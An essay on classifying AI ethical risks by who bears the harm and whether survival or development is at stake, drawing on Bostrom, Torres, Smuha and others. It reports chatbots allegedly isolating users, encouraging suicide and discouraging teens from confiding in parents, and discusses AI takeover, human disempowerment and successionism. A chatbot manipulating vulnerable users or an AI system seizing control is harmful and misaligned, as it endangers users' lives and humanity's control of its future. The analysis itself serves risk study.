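# Individual-level and species-level ethical risks of artificial intelligence

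## The two distinctions: one person or humanity, survival or development

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm individuals, and many researchers believe that it could also harm humanity as a whole. A chatbot might draw a lonely man towards suicide, for example, while a machine far more capable than any human would endanger everyone alive and prevent future generations if it pursued a goal incompatible with human survival. Writers on the ethics of AI often discuss both in one document and call both "risk", but the two dangers require different evidence, and different people can address them.

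Two distinctions help to keep such dangers apart. One concerns who bears the harm. An individual-level risk is a chance of harm that one can fully describe by saying what happens to particular people. A species-level risk is a chance of harm to humanity as a whole, including whether it continues and what it can become. Groups, institutions and societies lie in between. The other distinction concerns what is at stake. A survival risk is a risk that a person dies, or that humanity goes extinct. A development risk is a risk that a person or humanity lives on but loses abilities, freedom or prospects that matter. Crossing the two distinctions gives a four-cell grid:

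| | Survival | Development |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | A chatbot user dies by suicide | A pupil leaves the schoolwork to a chatbot and stops learning |
| **Humanity** | An AI system with badly chosen goals causes human extinction | People permanently lose control over the future |

There are already real cases of risk to individual survival. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 et al., 2026), the Chinese edition of a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a 36-year-old American who formed an emotional attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. According to the report, the chatbot cut him off from the real world and created a story in which the two could meet only after he left his body behind. His father sued Google. The account is second-hand and a lawsuit does not establish that the chatbot caused the death, but the case clearly shows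 the kind of harm involved.

In a Chinese newspaper column, *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, 王 (2026) reports that more and more teachers see obvious traces of AI in homework and fear for their students' ability to think independently. 王 compares thinking to a muscle that grows strong only through use. The column offers opinion rather than measurement, but it describes a harm that a count of deaths or injuries would miss, since the pupil is healthy and may even be getting better marks.

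The risks to humanity as a whole are known only through scenarios. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom imagined people giving a mathematical problem to a superintelligent machine, which turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He ranked this kind of programming mistake fourth among sudden routes to extinction, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The ranking was a rough order of probability, offered only as a basis for discussion. Humanity can also lose control without anyone being killed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists, alongside extinction, advanced systems that permanently disempower humanity and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

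### Ethical risk and ethical conflict

An ethical risk from AI is a chance that what people do with AI, or fail to do about it, will lead to harm that they have a moral reason to prevent. Bostrom holds that a risk exists whenever the best available knowledge leaves some probability of a bad outcome, even if the outcome later proves to have been impossible. His example is the first explosion of an atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. On his account, this was a risk to all of humankind, although we now know that it could not have happened. By the same reasoning, an AI catastrophe can be a risk today even if it is unlikely or later proves to have been impossible.

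The word "moral" separates ethical risk from technical failure and from breach of law. A tutoring program can work as intended and within the law and still leave pupils less able to think for themselves. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the English edition of the Fudan report (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses "AI ethics" to mean the moral principles, value judgments and norms that guide the governance of AI safety and risk. Ethical risks are the risks those principles are meant to address.

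An ethical conflict is a choice about AI in which protecting one cell of the grid does some harm in another. Suppose a company scans private conversations with its chatbot for signs that a user is suicidal. The scan may save lives, which serves individual survival, but it harms individual development by taking away some of the privacy in which people work out what they think. The same kind of conflict can arise for humanity. A government able to watch every laboratory might stop someone from using AI to design a lethal virus, but the same power could help a regime make itself permanent. Other conflicts cross the levels, as when a safety team has to divide a fixed budget between harms that users are reporting this month and tests for dangers that no one has yet seen.

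The phrase "ethical conflict" (伦理冲突) has another use in Chinese research. In *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突？*, a review of work on AI ethics, 谢, 陈 and 杨 (2019) use it to mean a conflict in the relation between humans and machines, which they trace to traditional, cautious and optimistic attitudes towards AI. A clash of attitudes may not involve a trade-off between cells.

The grid sorts risks, and a single AI system can pose several, so the cell a chatbot belongs in depends on the harm being considered. The same general-purpose chatbot may talk to a user in despair, write a pupil's essays and answer questions about dangerous viruses. If companies and ministries come to leave their decisions to its successors, it will also have contributed to a loss of human control.

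Anyone placing broad categories of risk on the grid also has to split them first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its category of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion, manipulation that may ruin one person's life, and the development of weapons that may kill millions. Its category for loss of human agency covers both the weakening of people's own abilities and a decline in human control.

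### Where the two distinctions come from

The distinction of levels comes from risk analysis. Bostrom proposed three dimensions for the size of a risk: scope, meaning how large a group is at risk; intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would suffer; and probability. Setting probability aside, he used three degrees of scope and two of intensity, which gives six categories. The examples are his:

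| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| **Local** | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An "endurable" harm can still be large. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons as endurable for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover, although the war could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. A terminal harm either annihilates its targets or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer hope for the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence.

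Bostrom defines an existential risk, the global and terminal category, as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers both extinction and survival in a permanently diminished state, so intensity, as he uses it, does not separate survival from development. For one person, a fatal crash and a life sentence are both terminal. He separates the two only when he divides existential risks into four classes, which he reworked in 2013. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", human life continues but never develops into the more advanced form he calls posthumanity. In "shrieks" and "whimpers", an advanced civilization does arise, but in a shriek it is very narrow, and in a whimper it gradually loses what people value.

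The four-cell grid keeps his two outer levels, treats local harms as an intermediate level, and puts survival and development on a separate axis. The development column is broader than his terminal one because it includes endurable losses, such as that of a pupil who learns nothing for a year and then catches up. Species-level risk is likewise broader than existential risk, which includes every risk of human extinction but only those risks to humanity's development whose outcome would be drastic and permanent. If AI helped keep a worldwide tyranny in power for ten years and the tyranny then collapsed, humanity would have suffered a grave loss of development but not an existential catastrophe.

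Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines that outlived us. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers instead to humanity's potential, so human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever succeeds us. The grid uses the second definition.

International law pairs survival with development at the level of the individual. Article 6 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989, recognizes every child's inherent right to life and requires states to ensure "to the maximum extent possible the survival and development of the child". States must therefore do more than keep children alive. The article sets no priority between survival and development if the two conflict.

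The Convention protects people under eighteen and places its duties on states. Applying its terms "survival" and "development" to adults, or to the conduct of AI companies, is an argument by analogy. The analogy holds for harm, since an adult too can stay alive but lose abilities or freedom. It is weaker for duties, because a child has a special claim to help in growing up, whereas an adult who lets a chatbot write all their letters may be exercising their freedom.

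### Published schemes that come close

No published scheme appears to name all four cells of the grid, which combines two distinctions that were published separately. Several schemes come close but draw only one of the distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts AI risks by severity and by scope, from personal through local and global to "pan-generational" risks that affect almost all future generations. It covers the levels more fully than the grid does, but groups extinction and permanent disempowerment together as existential risks. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five values to align AI with, including survival and education, and derives them from what humans need to continue as a species. It includes both survival and a form of development, but only at the level of the species.

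Chinese has terms for both distinctions: 个体 (the individual) and 类 (the species or kind), 生存 (survival) and 发展 (development). The legal paper *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* (张 and 李, 2018) comes closest to matching the two levels. It separates threats to the safety of humanity, shocks to social ethics and order, and threats to a person's life, data and privacy, so the last category includes both deaths and data leaks. *人工智能生存性风险* (姚 and 张, 2024) uses 生存性风险 (existential risk) broadly, to cover present-day problems with algorithms and employment as well as human extinction as the possible end point. It attributes the present-day problems mostly to AI systems with misdirected goals. *人工智能伦理问题与治理对策综述研究* (孙, 郭 and colleagues, 2025) is organized around users, firms and society, and has no category for humanity as such.

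*The Potential Issues and Crises of Artificial Intelligence Development* (Li, Li and Wei, 2024) sorts issues into three sizes. "Small" issues are the negative effects of AI on people, "medium" ones are conflicts between people and AI, and "large" ones are the replacement and destruction of humanity. These labels can mislead because they rank issues by how far AI has moved from tool to successor, rather than by how many people suffer or how much. The small issues, for example, include the decline of independent thinking and the loss of about ten million jobs.

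In Chinese philosophy, 类 ("species") means more than the sum of all people. *人类正在走向自觉的“类存在”*, an essay that is not about AI, describes human history as a movement from life centred on the group, through life centred on the individual, to life centred on the species. In *个性化的类本性*, an account of Gao Qinghai's "species philosophy", 孙 (2019) identifies its core as a species-nature that takes individual form. On this view, protecting the individual does not compete with protecting the species. In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, 王 applies the Marxist idea of species-essence to AI and concludes optimistically that AI enriches what humans are, that talk of the end of humanity is contrary to fact, and that the harm comes from capitalist uses of the technology. These works concern what it is to be human, but the grid requires only an answer to the narrower question of who bears a harm.

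The Fudan report divides AI risks differently from the four-cell grid. 杨 and colleagues separate empirical risks, such as misinformation, misuse and deception, from ontological risks, which are changes in the way humans exist. The English edition comes close to parts of the grid. Yang and colleagues associate human-level AI with the degradation of human capabilities, and superintelligence with the question of whether humanity can keep overall control.

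Their treatment of the suicide also challenges these distinctions. 杨 and colleagues take it as a sign that people and AI are forming a new kind of shared space, rather than as one man's misfortune with a faulty product. In this space, constant interaction changes a user's feelings and judgment, so risk no longer comes from outside to a person who is already formed. If they are right, an account of what happened to this one man is incomplete. Yet a single case, told at second hand, cannot show that human existence in general is changing. The death itself belongs under individual survival, and whether there is a wider change is a further question that needs evidence from many more people.

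### What the sorting is for

Sorting a risk helps with four practical decisions. The first is what evidence to use. After a death, investigators can read the conversations and the medical record and look for similar cases. Researchers can test pupils who do and do not use AI, then test them again a year later. But there are no past human extinctions to study. Bostrom argues that trial and error therefore cannot work for existential risks, because no one would be left in a position to learn from the error, and that people must act on foresight and accept the costs.

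The choice of measures depends on the evidence. The death rate among users reveals little about whether the survivors are still learning, and neither that rate nor a measure of learning gives the probability that humans will lose control of AI.

Li and colleagues argue that classifying problems helps people decide which to deal with first, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses scope and severity to separate risks that need attention now from those that need longer preparation. But the grid alone does not determine the order. Bostrom points out that the harm of an existential catastrophe is greater if we count the welfare of future generations, and that how much greater depends on whether we discount benefits far in the future. Someone who gives those generations little weight, or who trusts documented harm over forecasts, can accept the whole grid and still put the chatbot user first.

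The remaining decision is who should act. When a risk falls on individuals, a company can change its chatbot, a school can change how it sets homework, and a court can award damages. Protection against extinction benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so Bostrom argues that markets may provide too little of it and states may have to act together. He also argues that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse failing to take countermeasures against a major existential risk. Many governments would dispute that. His position also gives people a motive to describe a risk as existential when it is not, which is a good reason to classify risks carefully.

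An analyst then decides whether a person, a group or humanity is at risk, and whether the risk is to survival or development, first for one person and then for humanity. The analyst also traces how harm to individuals becomes harm to humanity, measures the risk at each level, and chooses between interests when they conflict. Finally, the analyst checks the result for errors and identifies what the classification cannot settle.

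## Deciding who is at risk: a person, a group or humanity

An analyst can find the level of a risk by asking three questions about the harm, in this order:

1. Can one state the whole harm person by person? If so, the risk is at the individual level, however many people it involves.
2. If something is left over, who bears it: a group, an institution or a society?
3. Does it reach everyone alive, or those who would come later? If so, the risk is at the species level. If not, it stays at the intermediate level.

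A risk is at the individual level if a list of what happened to each person would describe all of the harm. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose to ten thousand patients, the risk has a wide scope but is still at the individual level. If judges sign software-drafted rulings without reading them, the list would include the defendants who receive wrong sentences. But it would leave out a loss to the whole society, including people who never go to court, because nobody now answers for what the courts decide.

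A practical way to tell whether a harm falls on individuals or on a society as a whole is to ask whether anyone could undo it for one person and leave it in place for everyone else. A hospital can treat one patient out of ten thousand. Nobody can make the courts accountable to only one citizen, so writing "lives under unaccountable courts" beside every citizen's name would only repeat one fact about the society several million times.

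The questions concern who bears the harm, not what caused it. A faulty update might crash a thousand driverless cars in one morning, but each injury would still count as harm to the person injured.

If humanity went extinct, a list of the deaths would have about eight billion lines. It would leave out the people who would otherwise have been born later. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of these future people makes extinction worse than the deaths alone, but an analyst can record this omission without settling the question.

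### Levels between the person and the species

Legal scholarship also describes harms that are more than the sum of harms to individuals. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts the harms of AI by whose interest they set back. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to the members of a group, who may have only their skin colour in common. Societal harm sets back an interest of society as a whole, beyond the harms to its individual members. For example, a campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters damages the election even for people it never targeted.

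Collective harm in Smuha's scheme is a sum of individual harms, so it belongs at the individual level of the four-cell grid. The scheme has no obvious place for a loss that a group suffers as a group. If the children of a small language community speak to AI systems only in English and their own language dies out, the loss is more than a sum of individual losses, yet the wider society may hardly notice. The scheme also has no level above society for humanity.

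Smuha treats societal harm separately because EU law relies largely on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and they often do not. They may not know that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. Or they may have agreed to share their data in return for something they wanted, even though some of the consequences fall on other people. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that this gap remains because EU rules still focus on technical risks, illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals, and so miss effects on society that build up through the repeated use of lawful products.

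Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, propose individual, societal and environmental levels after finding that four earlier classifications all left out important issues. The individual level covers safety, privacy, autonomy and dignity. The societal level covers consequences for groups and for society as a whole, so it does not separate harm to a minority from harm to a whole country. Hackl, Müller and Sailer (2025), in *The AI Literacy Heptagon*, list the issues at this level as fairness, accountability, transparency, surveillance, the controllability of AI, democracy and civil rights, job replacement, and human relationships. Loss of control over AI is therefore in the same category as loss of a job. Huang and colleagues mention human extinction only when they describe a classification from the European Parliament's research service, which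 puts it under public trust in AI.

Their environmental level adds something that the three questions miss, because damage to a forest may matter even if no person suffers from it. But the environment is a different kind of bearer, not a larger one, and the grid counts environmental damage only when it harms people, societies or later generations.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* as voluntary guidance for developers of general-purpose AI. They ask developers to identify impacts on individuals, on groups (especially vulnerable ones) and on society, including the environment. A separate list covers factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic, such as misuse for biological weapons and loss of control over a system. The list describes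 how serious harm could happen but not who would suffer it. Loss of control might wreck one company's records or endanger everyone alive, so a developer who finds that factor in a model still has to work out who is at risk.

The most detailed set of intermediate levels comes from healthcare. *Multi Scale Ethics* (Smallman, 2022) proposes considering a technology's effects on individuals, groups and communities, institutions, the nation and the world, as well as its effects over time. Smallman's example is GP at Hand, an app that offered patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) online consultations with a general practitioner. The app clearly benefited people short of time. But according to official papers in Smallman's area, its £21 million bill was a key driver of proposed cuts that would leave local surgeries with fewer morning, evening and weekend appointments.

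People who had never used the app could thus lose appointments because of it, and those losses could be listed patient by patient. The app also made it unclear whether the NHS as a whole should still budget by area if a doctor can see patients who live anywhere, a problem that a list of patients would not capture. Smallman accepts that one could see the protest as directed at a policy rather than at AI, but argues that such technologies are unusually hard to separate from their social effects.

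Smallman also read seven sets of ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare and found that they treated effects on groups as accumulated effects on individuals. None covered the new effects a technology might have at a larger scale. Smallman's own framework includes these effects, as well as the ways effects at one scale create effects at another. It does not rank the scales by importance. At the largest scale, its questions are about the planet's sustainability, geopolitics and whether a technology locks people into particular arrangements. They do not cover human survival, which is unsurprising in a framework for health services.

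The scale in *The AI Risk Spectrum* extends furthest. Above its global level, which covers all or much of the human population, it has a "trans-generational" level for harm to numerous generations, followed by a pan-generational level. It makes fewer distinctions in the middle of the scale, where "local" covers both a region and a distinct group, and there is no level for an institution such as a parliament.

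It also calls a risk catastrophic, as opposed to local, when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and is geographically widespread. However, the number of people affected is not enough to determine whether a harm is to individuals, groups or the species. A disaster that killed one person in ten would do enormous harm to individuals and societies, but it would be a species-level harm only if its effects also reached everyone else or changed what later generations could become.

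The schemes match the grid's levels as follows:

| Scheme | One person | Groups, institutions and societies | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuha | Individual; collective, as a sum | Societal | No level |
| Huang and colleagues | Individual | Societal | No level |
| Barrett and colleagues | Individuals | Groups; society | No level, but a list of catastrophic factors |
| Smallman | Individual | Groups and communities; institution; nation | Globally; over time |
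| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Personal | Local | Global; trans-generational; pan-generational |

### Separating space from time

Smallman's framework and *The AI Risk Spectrum* both treat time as the last step on a scale of size, after the whole world. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects to this arrangement in the grid that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008, which added a "transgenerational" row to Bostrom's original three: personal, local and global. The original rows describe how far a harm spreads in space, while the new row describes its spread in both space and time. The grid therefore implies that a harm to one person or one place cannot last for generations.

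Torres's counterexample is a survivable mutation in the cells that produce eggs or sperm. It begins with one person, but that person's descendants can inherit it indefinitely, and the 2008 grid has no box for it. Ageing is also hard to classify, because it is global and kills people, but children replace their parents, so humanity does not die out. Torres suspects that Bostrom added the extra row to distinguish ageing from extinction.

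The proposed repair measures the scope of a harm separately in space, by how many people it affects at one moment, and in time, by how many it affects over a longer period. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Torres classes the bombing of Hiroshima as local but transgenerational, because several generations have had to deal with its effects. Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, was local and affected a single generation.

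The repair works for the mutation, which is now personal in space and transgenerational in time, but not for ageing. Torres calls ageing "generational", but people in every generation grow old and die, so over a long period it affects everyone. Torres gets the desired answer only by changing the question from how many people a harm affects to whether the population ends. Ageing is simpler to classify person by person. Each person ages and dies, and a doctor with a cure could in principle save one patient and not the next. The harm consists entirely of what happens to each person, so ageing is an individual-level harm, even though it happens to everyone.

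The word "transgenerational" is ambiguous. In the essay that discusses Hiroshima, it covers effects on several generations, but in *A New Typology of Risks* it means something like permanent. Writing down the expected duration avoids the confusion. Reach can also grow over time. If a few engineers choose the values of a system that the whole world depends on a century later, the analyst should record the reach at its widest.

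With these changes, the two axes and the test give the following results:

| Harm | Widest reach | Duration | Anything left over? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable mutation | One family | Indefinite | No | Individual |
| Ageing | Everyone | Every generation | No | Individual |
| Rigged national election | One society | Years | Yes | Intermediate |
| Worldwide tyranny that collapses | Everyone | Ten years | Yes | Species |
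| Human extinction | Everyone | Permanent | Yes | Species |

Neither axis determines the level. Ageing affects as many people as extinction does, and the mutation may outlast the tyranny by thousands of years. The mutation also shows that "those who would come later" in the test means later generations of humanity at large, not just one person's descendants.

### What "humanity" names

The word "humanity" can mean everyone now alive, the biological species through time, or any intelligent beings that succeed us. The first meaning is useful for asking how many people a harm affects today, but it cannot be what people mean by the survival of humanity, because everyone now alive will probably be dead in about 120 years even without a catastrophe.

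Torres shows that the other two meanings also give odd results. Suppose humans evolve over millions of years into a new species that is wiser, healthier and kinder. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, this is human extinction, even though the change seems good. Now suppose someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its descendants become superintelligent, kill every human and colonize space. If what matters is intelligent life that began on Earth, as in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, this is not an existential catastrophe.

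Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims of an existential catastrophe as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the expected answer in both cases, since most people would welcome the wiser species and dread the extremist machines. But people do not all care about the same successors.

*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) describes people who would accept being replaced by AI, a view known as successionism. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has said that "we should not resist succession". Some successionists think that greater intelligence will and should prevail, while others think that machines could have far more wellbeing than humans. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates, which are not survey results, that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI will be fitter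 to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. Under Torres's definition, anyone who holds such a view could deny that the replacement of every human by AI was an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks avoids this ambiguity by using a separate term, "hx-risk", for the case in which humans disappear and AI takes their place.

He is most worried about utilitarians in AI companies, who judge outcomes by total wellbeing. He grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but fears that some would accept a risk of it for the sake of a vast number of happy machines. A utilitarian can reply that machines with badly chosen goals would not produce that happiness, which is a strong reason to prevent a takeover. This reply is weaker if the machines would flourish, which is also when the meaning of "humanity" matters most.

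In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli approaches the problem by asking what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism. On this view, a machine without a biological body could not be one of us, and if machines replaced humans, we would be extinct however well the machines did. To allow for evolution, Sauchelli considers widening "us" to include organisms that are properly related to *Homo sapiens*, for instance by descent and a shared capacity for language and culture.

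One of Sauchelli's cases is a problem even for the wider version. The environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with non-biological material, keeping little more than the upper parts of their brains. An animalist has to call this extinction, but Sauchelli suspects that many people who work on existential risk would disagree.

They might prefer the psychological approach, on which each of us is a mind or self that lasts as long as enough of its mental life continues. The people with artificial bodies would then survive. Whether an AI could be one of us depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness needs living tissue, digital systems are excluded. If it depends only on how mental states work together, as functionalists hold, an AI with the right mental life might count, and a future with only such AIs would not necessarily be our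 extinction. Sauchelli does not choose between the theories but doubts that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness. He adds that they might deserve moral recognition even if they are not among us.

However, a newly built AI might think and feel much as people do without continuing the life of anyone who had ever lived. If such machines killed everyone, the functionalist argument could at most rule out the species-level harm, and eight billion individual deaths would remain.

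Another possibility is to define humanity by what people value about it. Sauchelli discusses a proposal by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to us that human bodies continue. Sauchelli replies that we would need a good reason to care about bodily kinship. Hendrycks offers a possible reason in Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to, as parents do about their children. But connections can be cultural as well as biological, so a successionist could argue that machines trained on centuries of human writing are connected to us too.

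The choice of meaning changes the verdict in these cases:

| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Humans and their biological descendants | Any intelligent successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into a wiser species | Extinction | Humanity continues | Humanity continues |
| People replace their bodies but keep their minds | Extinction | Extinction | Humanity continues |
| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilization | Extinction | Extinction | Humanity continues |
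| AI kills everyone and then breaks down | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

The four-cell grid follows the middle column, so replacement by AI counts as extinction. This classification leaves open whether the machines' lives would have value. The case of the people who replace their bodies is harder to classify, and an analyst who calls it extinction should add that many people would not.

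### Facial recognition: one example through the test

Suppose the police in a capital city scan crowds with a facial recognition system. The system wrongly matches a man to a photograph of a suspect, and officers arrest him at work. He spends two nights in a cell and loses his job. This harm is at the individual level because it consists entirely of what happened to him. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023), which summarizes Smuha's scheme, gives a similar example, in which biased facial recognition leads to a wrongful prosecution.

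If a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with darker faces and forty people of colour are falsely arrested, each victim can be listed. This is a collective harm in Smuha's sense but is still at the individual level. Smuha, who also uses biased facial recognition as an example, points out that everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, whatever their own colour and whether or not the system ever scans them. A court can compensate each of the forty people, but it cannot make society more equal for one resident alone. The harm to this shared interest falls on the society, and does not reach everyone alive or later generations at large, so it is at the intermediate level.

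News of the arrests spreads, and thousands of people stay away from a demonstration because they expect the cameras to identify them. Each person's lost chance to protest can go on the list, although many would call it a small loss and few would go to court over it. The list would not show that the demonstration was too small for the government to notice. Residents who never meant to march have also lost a check on their rulers, which is another intermediate-level harm. A more accurate system would lead to fewer false arrests, but it might make this harm worse by identifying protesters more reliably and keeping more of them at home.

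The government then uses the cameras to find opposition organizers and stays in power for forty years. The whole country has lost the ability to change its rulers, and people born under the regime have never had it. The harm is still at the intermediate level as long as people elsewhere can live differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly treats AI surveillance that helps authoritarians control hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, since recovery generally remains possible. The harm would reach the species level if governments everywhere kept power this way, or if one such regime came to rule the world, though the man's arrest is no evidence of how likely that is.

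## Telling survival from development risks for one person

For one person, survival risks include any injury or illness that threatens life, and development risks include harm to learning, judgment, relationships or control of one's own life. The man police arrested after a false match stayed alive but lost two nights of freedom and his job, which were development losses. If he had needed insulin and the officers had withheld it, the arrest would also have threatened his survival.

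Physical injury can be a survival risk or a development risk, depending on whether it threatens the person's life. If a surgical robot damages a violinist's nerve and leaves her unable to play, the harm falls under development because her life was never in danger, even though the injury is permanent. If a chatbot recommends the wrong drug and the patient almost dies of an allergic reaction, the harm falls under survival, even if he is home in two days. Survival risks are not always worse than development risks, since many people would rather run a small risk of death than lose their sight for certain.

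### Which losses count

Losing an ability is not always a harm. Most people who own a calculator can no longer do long division quickly, and few mind having lost the skill. The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1979 and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed, is one way to decide which losses matter. Under this approach, how well someone's life is going depends on what they are really able to do and be, rather than on their income or how satisfied they feel.

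Sen distinguishes functionings, the things a person does or is, from capabilities, the real opportunities to achieve them. In his example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat. Similarly, two office workers may both leave all their letters to a chatbot. The first could still write a good letter but prefers to spend the time with her children. The second tries to write one and finds that he no longer can. Their functioning is the same, but only the second has lost a capability.

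In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities. The first, life, is the ability to live to the end of a life of normal length, and it corresponds to survival. Bodily health belongs to both survival and development. Learning matches senses, imagination and thought. Judgment matches practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and to plan one's life by it. Relationships come under affiliation. Control of one's own life comes partly under practical reason and partly under control over one's environment, which includes political participation, property and work.

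Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities because he thinks people should choose and weigh them through public discussion. This disagreement affects how an analyst classifies AI companions. Nussbaum describes affiliation in terms of concern for other human beings, so on her view a user whose only friend is a chatbot lacks something important, however content they are. On Sen's view, a community could decide after debate that such a friendship counts as affiliation. But both writers warn that people adjust their wishes to what they have, so a user's contentment doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

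Nussbaum also gives a reason for children's special claim to help in growing up. A government should usually leave adults free not to use a capability, but it may require children to go to school, because their later capabilities depend on it.

For each loss, an analyst should ask how severe it is, how long it would last if nobody did anything, and what it would take to reverse it. The last two questions can have different answers. A gap in a pupil's knowledge may last for life because nobody notices it, although a few months of teaching would close it. Courts and regulators set their own thresholds for serious harm, but these questions come before any threshold. Applied to some invented cases, they give answers like these:

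| Loss | Severity | Duration if nobody acts | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's spelling gets worse after years of autocorrection | Slight | Years | Practice |
| A pupil never learns fractions | Moderate, since later mathematics depends on them | Possibly life | A few months of teaching |
| A user drops all their friends for a chatbot | Severe | Unknown | New friendships, though some old friends may not return |
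| An AI service leaks a user's medical secret to an employer | Moderate or severe | Months or years | Nothing, since the employer cannot unlearn it |

### Suicide and the state lawsuits

Eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states allege the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their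 parents, the authorities or friends.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's complaint cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint also cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. If the chatbot helped him, the victims faced a survival risk from a product they may never have used. Daily Sabah's *Florida sues OpenAI in first state-level case against ChatGPT* reports that the state also accuses the company of impairing users' critical thinking, so the case covers development risks too.

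In response to the eight states, OpenAI said it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It added that no system can be perfect and it wants to work with states on policies for the whole AI industry. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and Fortune points out that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections do not work as intended.

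Like the lawsuit over Gemini, the complaints do not establish that the chatbot caused any deaths, and the states chose which cases to include. Even a victory in court might leave the question open, because the states are suing under consumer protection laws, which mainly address whether a company misled its customers. A judge could find that OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing without deciding why a particular user died, and a settlement would reveal even less about causes.

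### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or one in 670, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. At 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

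The true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to find a useful proportion of the people at risk. When a problem is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of users were really planning suicide and that the system found all of them, but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. About 400,000 of the 1.2 million people it flagged would be false alarms. The system may also miss people who hide their intentions. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be in distress for many weeks.

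Even a perfect count would not show how the chatbot affected these people. Someone may open ChatGPT because they are already in despair. Among 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, some would die by suicide whether or not they had used a chatbot. Investigators would therefore find deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT even if it had saved more people than it harmed. The rarity of such conversations, which OpenAI emphasizes, does not prove the company blameless either. If the chatbot led only one in ten thousand of these people to kill themselves, it would cause 120 deaths a week.

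OpenAI also reports that, by its automated grading, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores measure only whether the model's replies meet the company's own standards. Clinicians who judged responses in this and related areas agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A better test would give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of users and compare later hospital admissions and deaths in the two halves.

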